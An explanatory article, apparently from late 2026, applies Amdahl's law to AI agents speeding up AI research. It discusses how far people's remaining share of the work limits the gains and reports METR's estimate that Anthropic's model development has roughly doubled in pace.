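Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and running quick experiments and 50 spent deciding what to do and making sense of the results. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, that work takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

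$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, originally used to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it is sped up. Further improvements in agents soon add little if they only speed up the same half of the work. At 100 times the original speed, that half takes half a day, and the whole project still takes 50.5 days. Running several projects in parallel doesn't avoid the limit, because each one still needs 50 days of a person's attention. That person can finish at most twice as many projects as before.

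At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff now have more ideas and tools than the company can follow up. This is one reason why even the 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's small training program is weak evidence about the pace of AI development.

Computing is another limit, and OpenAI says it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

#### The part that people still do may shrink

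Amdahl's law treats the share of work left to people as fixed, but agents may take over more of it. The table assumes that agents do their share ten times faster.

| Share of the work done by agents | Overall speed-up | Limit if that work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Taking over half of the remaining work raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 3.1, much more than making agents infinitely fast at their original half would. Anthropic makes a similar argument, suggesting that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work and that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. If people kept 5% of the work and agents did the rest ten times faster, research would go about 6.9 times as fast.

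The argument's arithmetic is right, but the 5% is hard to verify. Nobody has published a careful account of how AI researchers divide their time between judgement and other work, and the two are often mixed. A researcher may realise that an idea is wrong while writing the code to test it. In the first example, people also spend 50 of the project's 55 days on work that agents can't do, so the share of that work looks larger as soon as the rest gets faster.

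That share also affects the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. If each new model only gets faster at the same half of the work, the overall speedup rises from 1.8 towards 2 and the loop dies out. If each new model also takes over half of what people still do, the gains continue. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) consider this in an Elasticity Institute report on the economics of self-improving AI. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, the report separates broad AI abilities from narrow ones and discusses what happens if only the narrow ones speed up. They say it also calls for more data on where AI is weaker than human researchers, and the two rejected papers provide a small amount of that data.

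#### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If every line of useful code still needs as much non-coding work as before, engineers who used to spend half their time on that work could at most double their output, however fast coding became. Under the same assumption, output could rise eightfold only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of their time.

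That seems unlikely for researchers, so part of the assumption is probably wrong. Easier coding might replace some of the other work, for example when trying an idea is quicker than discussing it. Or much of the new code might be less valuable than the old code was. A commenter on Kwa's post reports something like this, saying that easier coding lets their team test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa stresses that the modelling is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

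People also disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which would mean about a 40-fold gain if its staff were really four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about 5 times as fast would be enough, and says that another group's forecasting model implies about 8 times. If the lower guesses are right, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would put Anthropic most of the way to the speedup needed. The post also treats this as a reason to doubt that the staff's answers were accurate.

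### The measured pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence would be a change in how quickly new models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR, which the company had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, published a higher estimate on 5 November.

According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, so its estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate covers the tasks that are easiest to measure, and models may be improving more slowly at the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

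METR also concluded that AI mainly helps Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". A doubling under those conditions would support METR's criticism in May that Anthropic's argument about risk overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. So forecasts of full automation, such as Greenblatt's, don't cover everything that matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the estimate, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

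Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies speed up.
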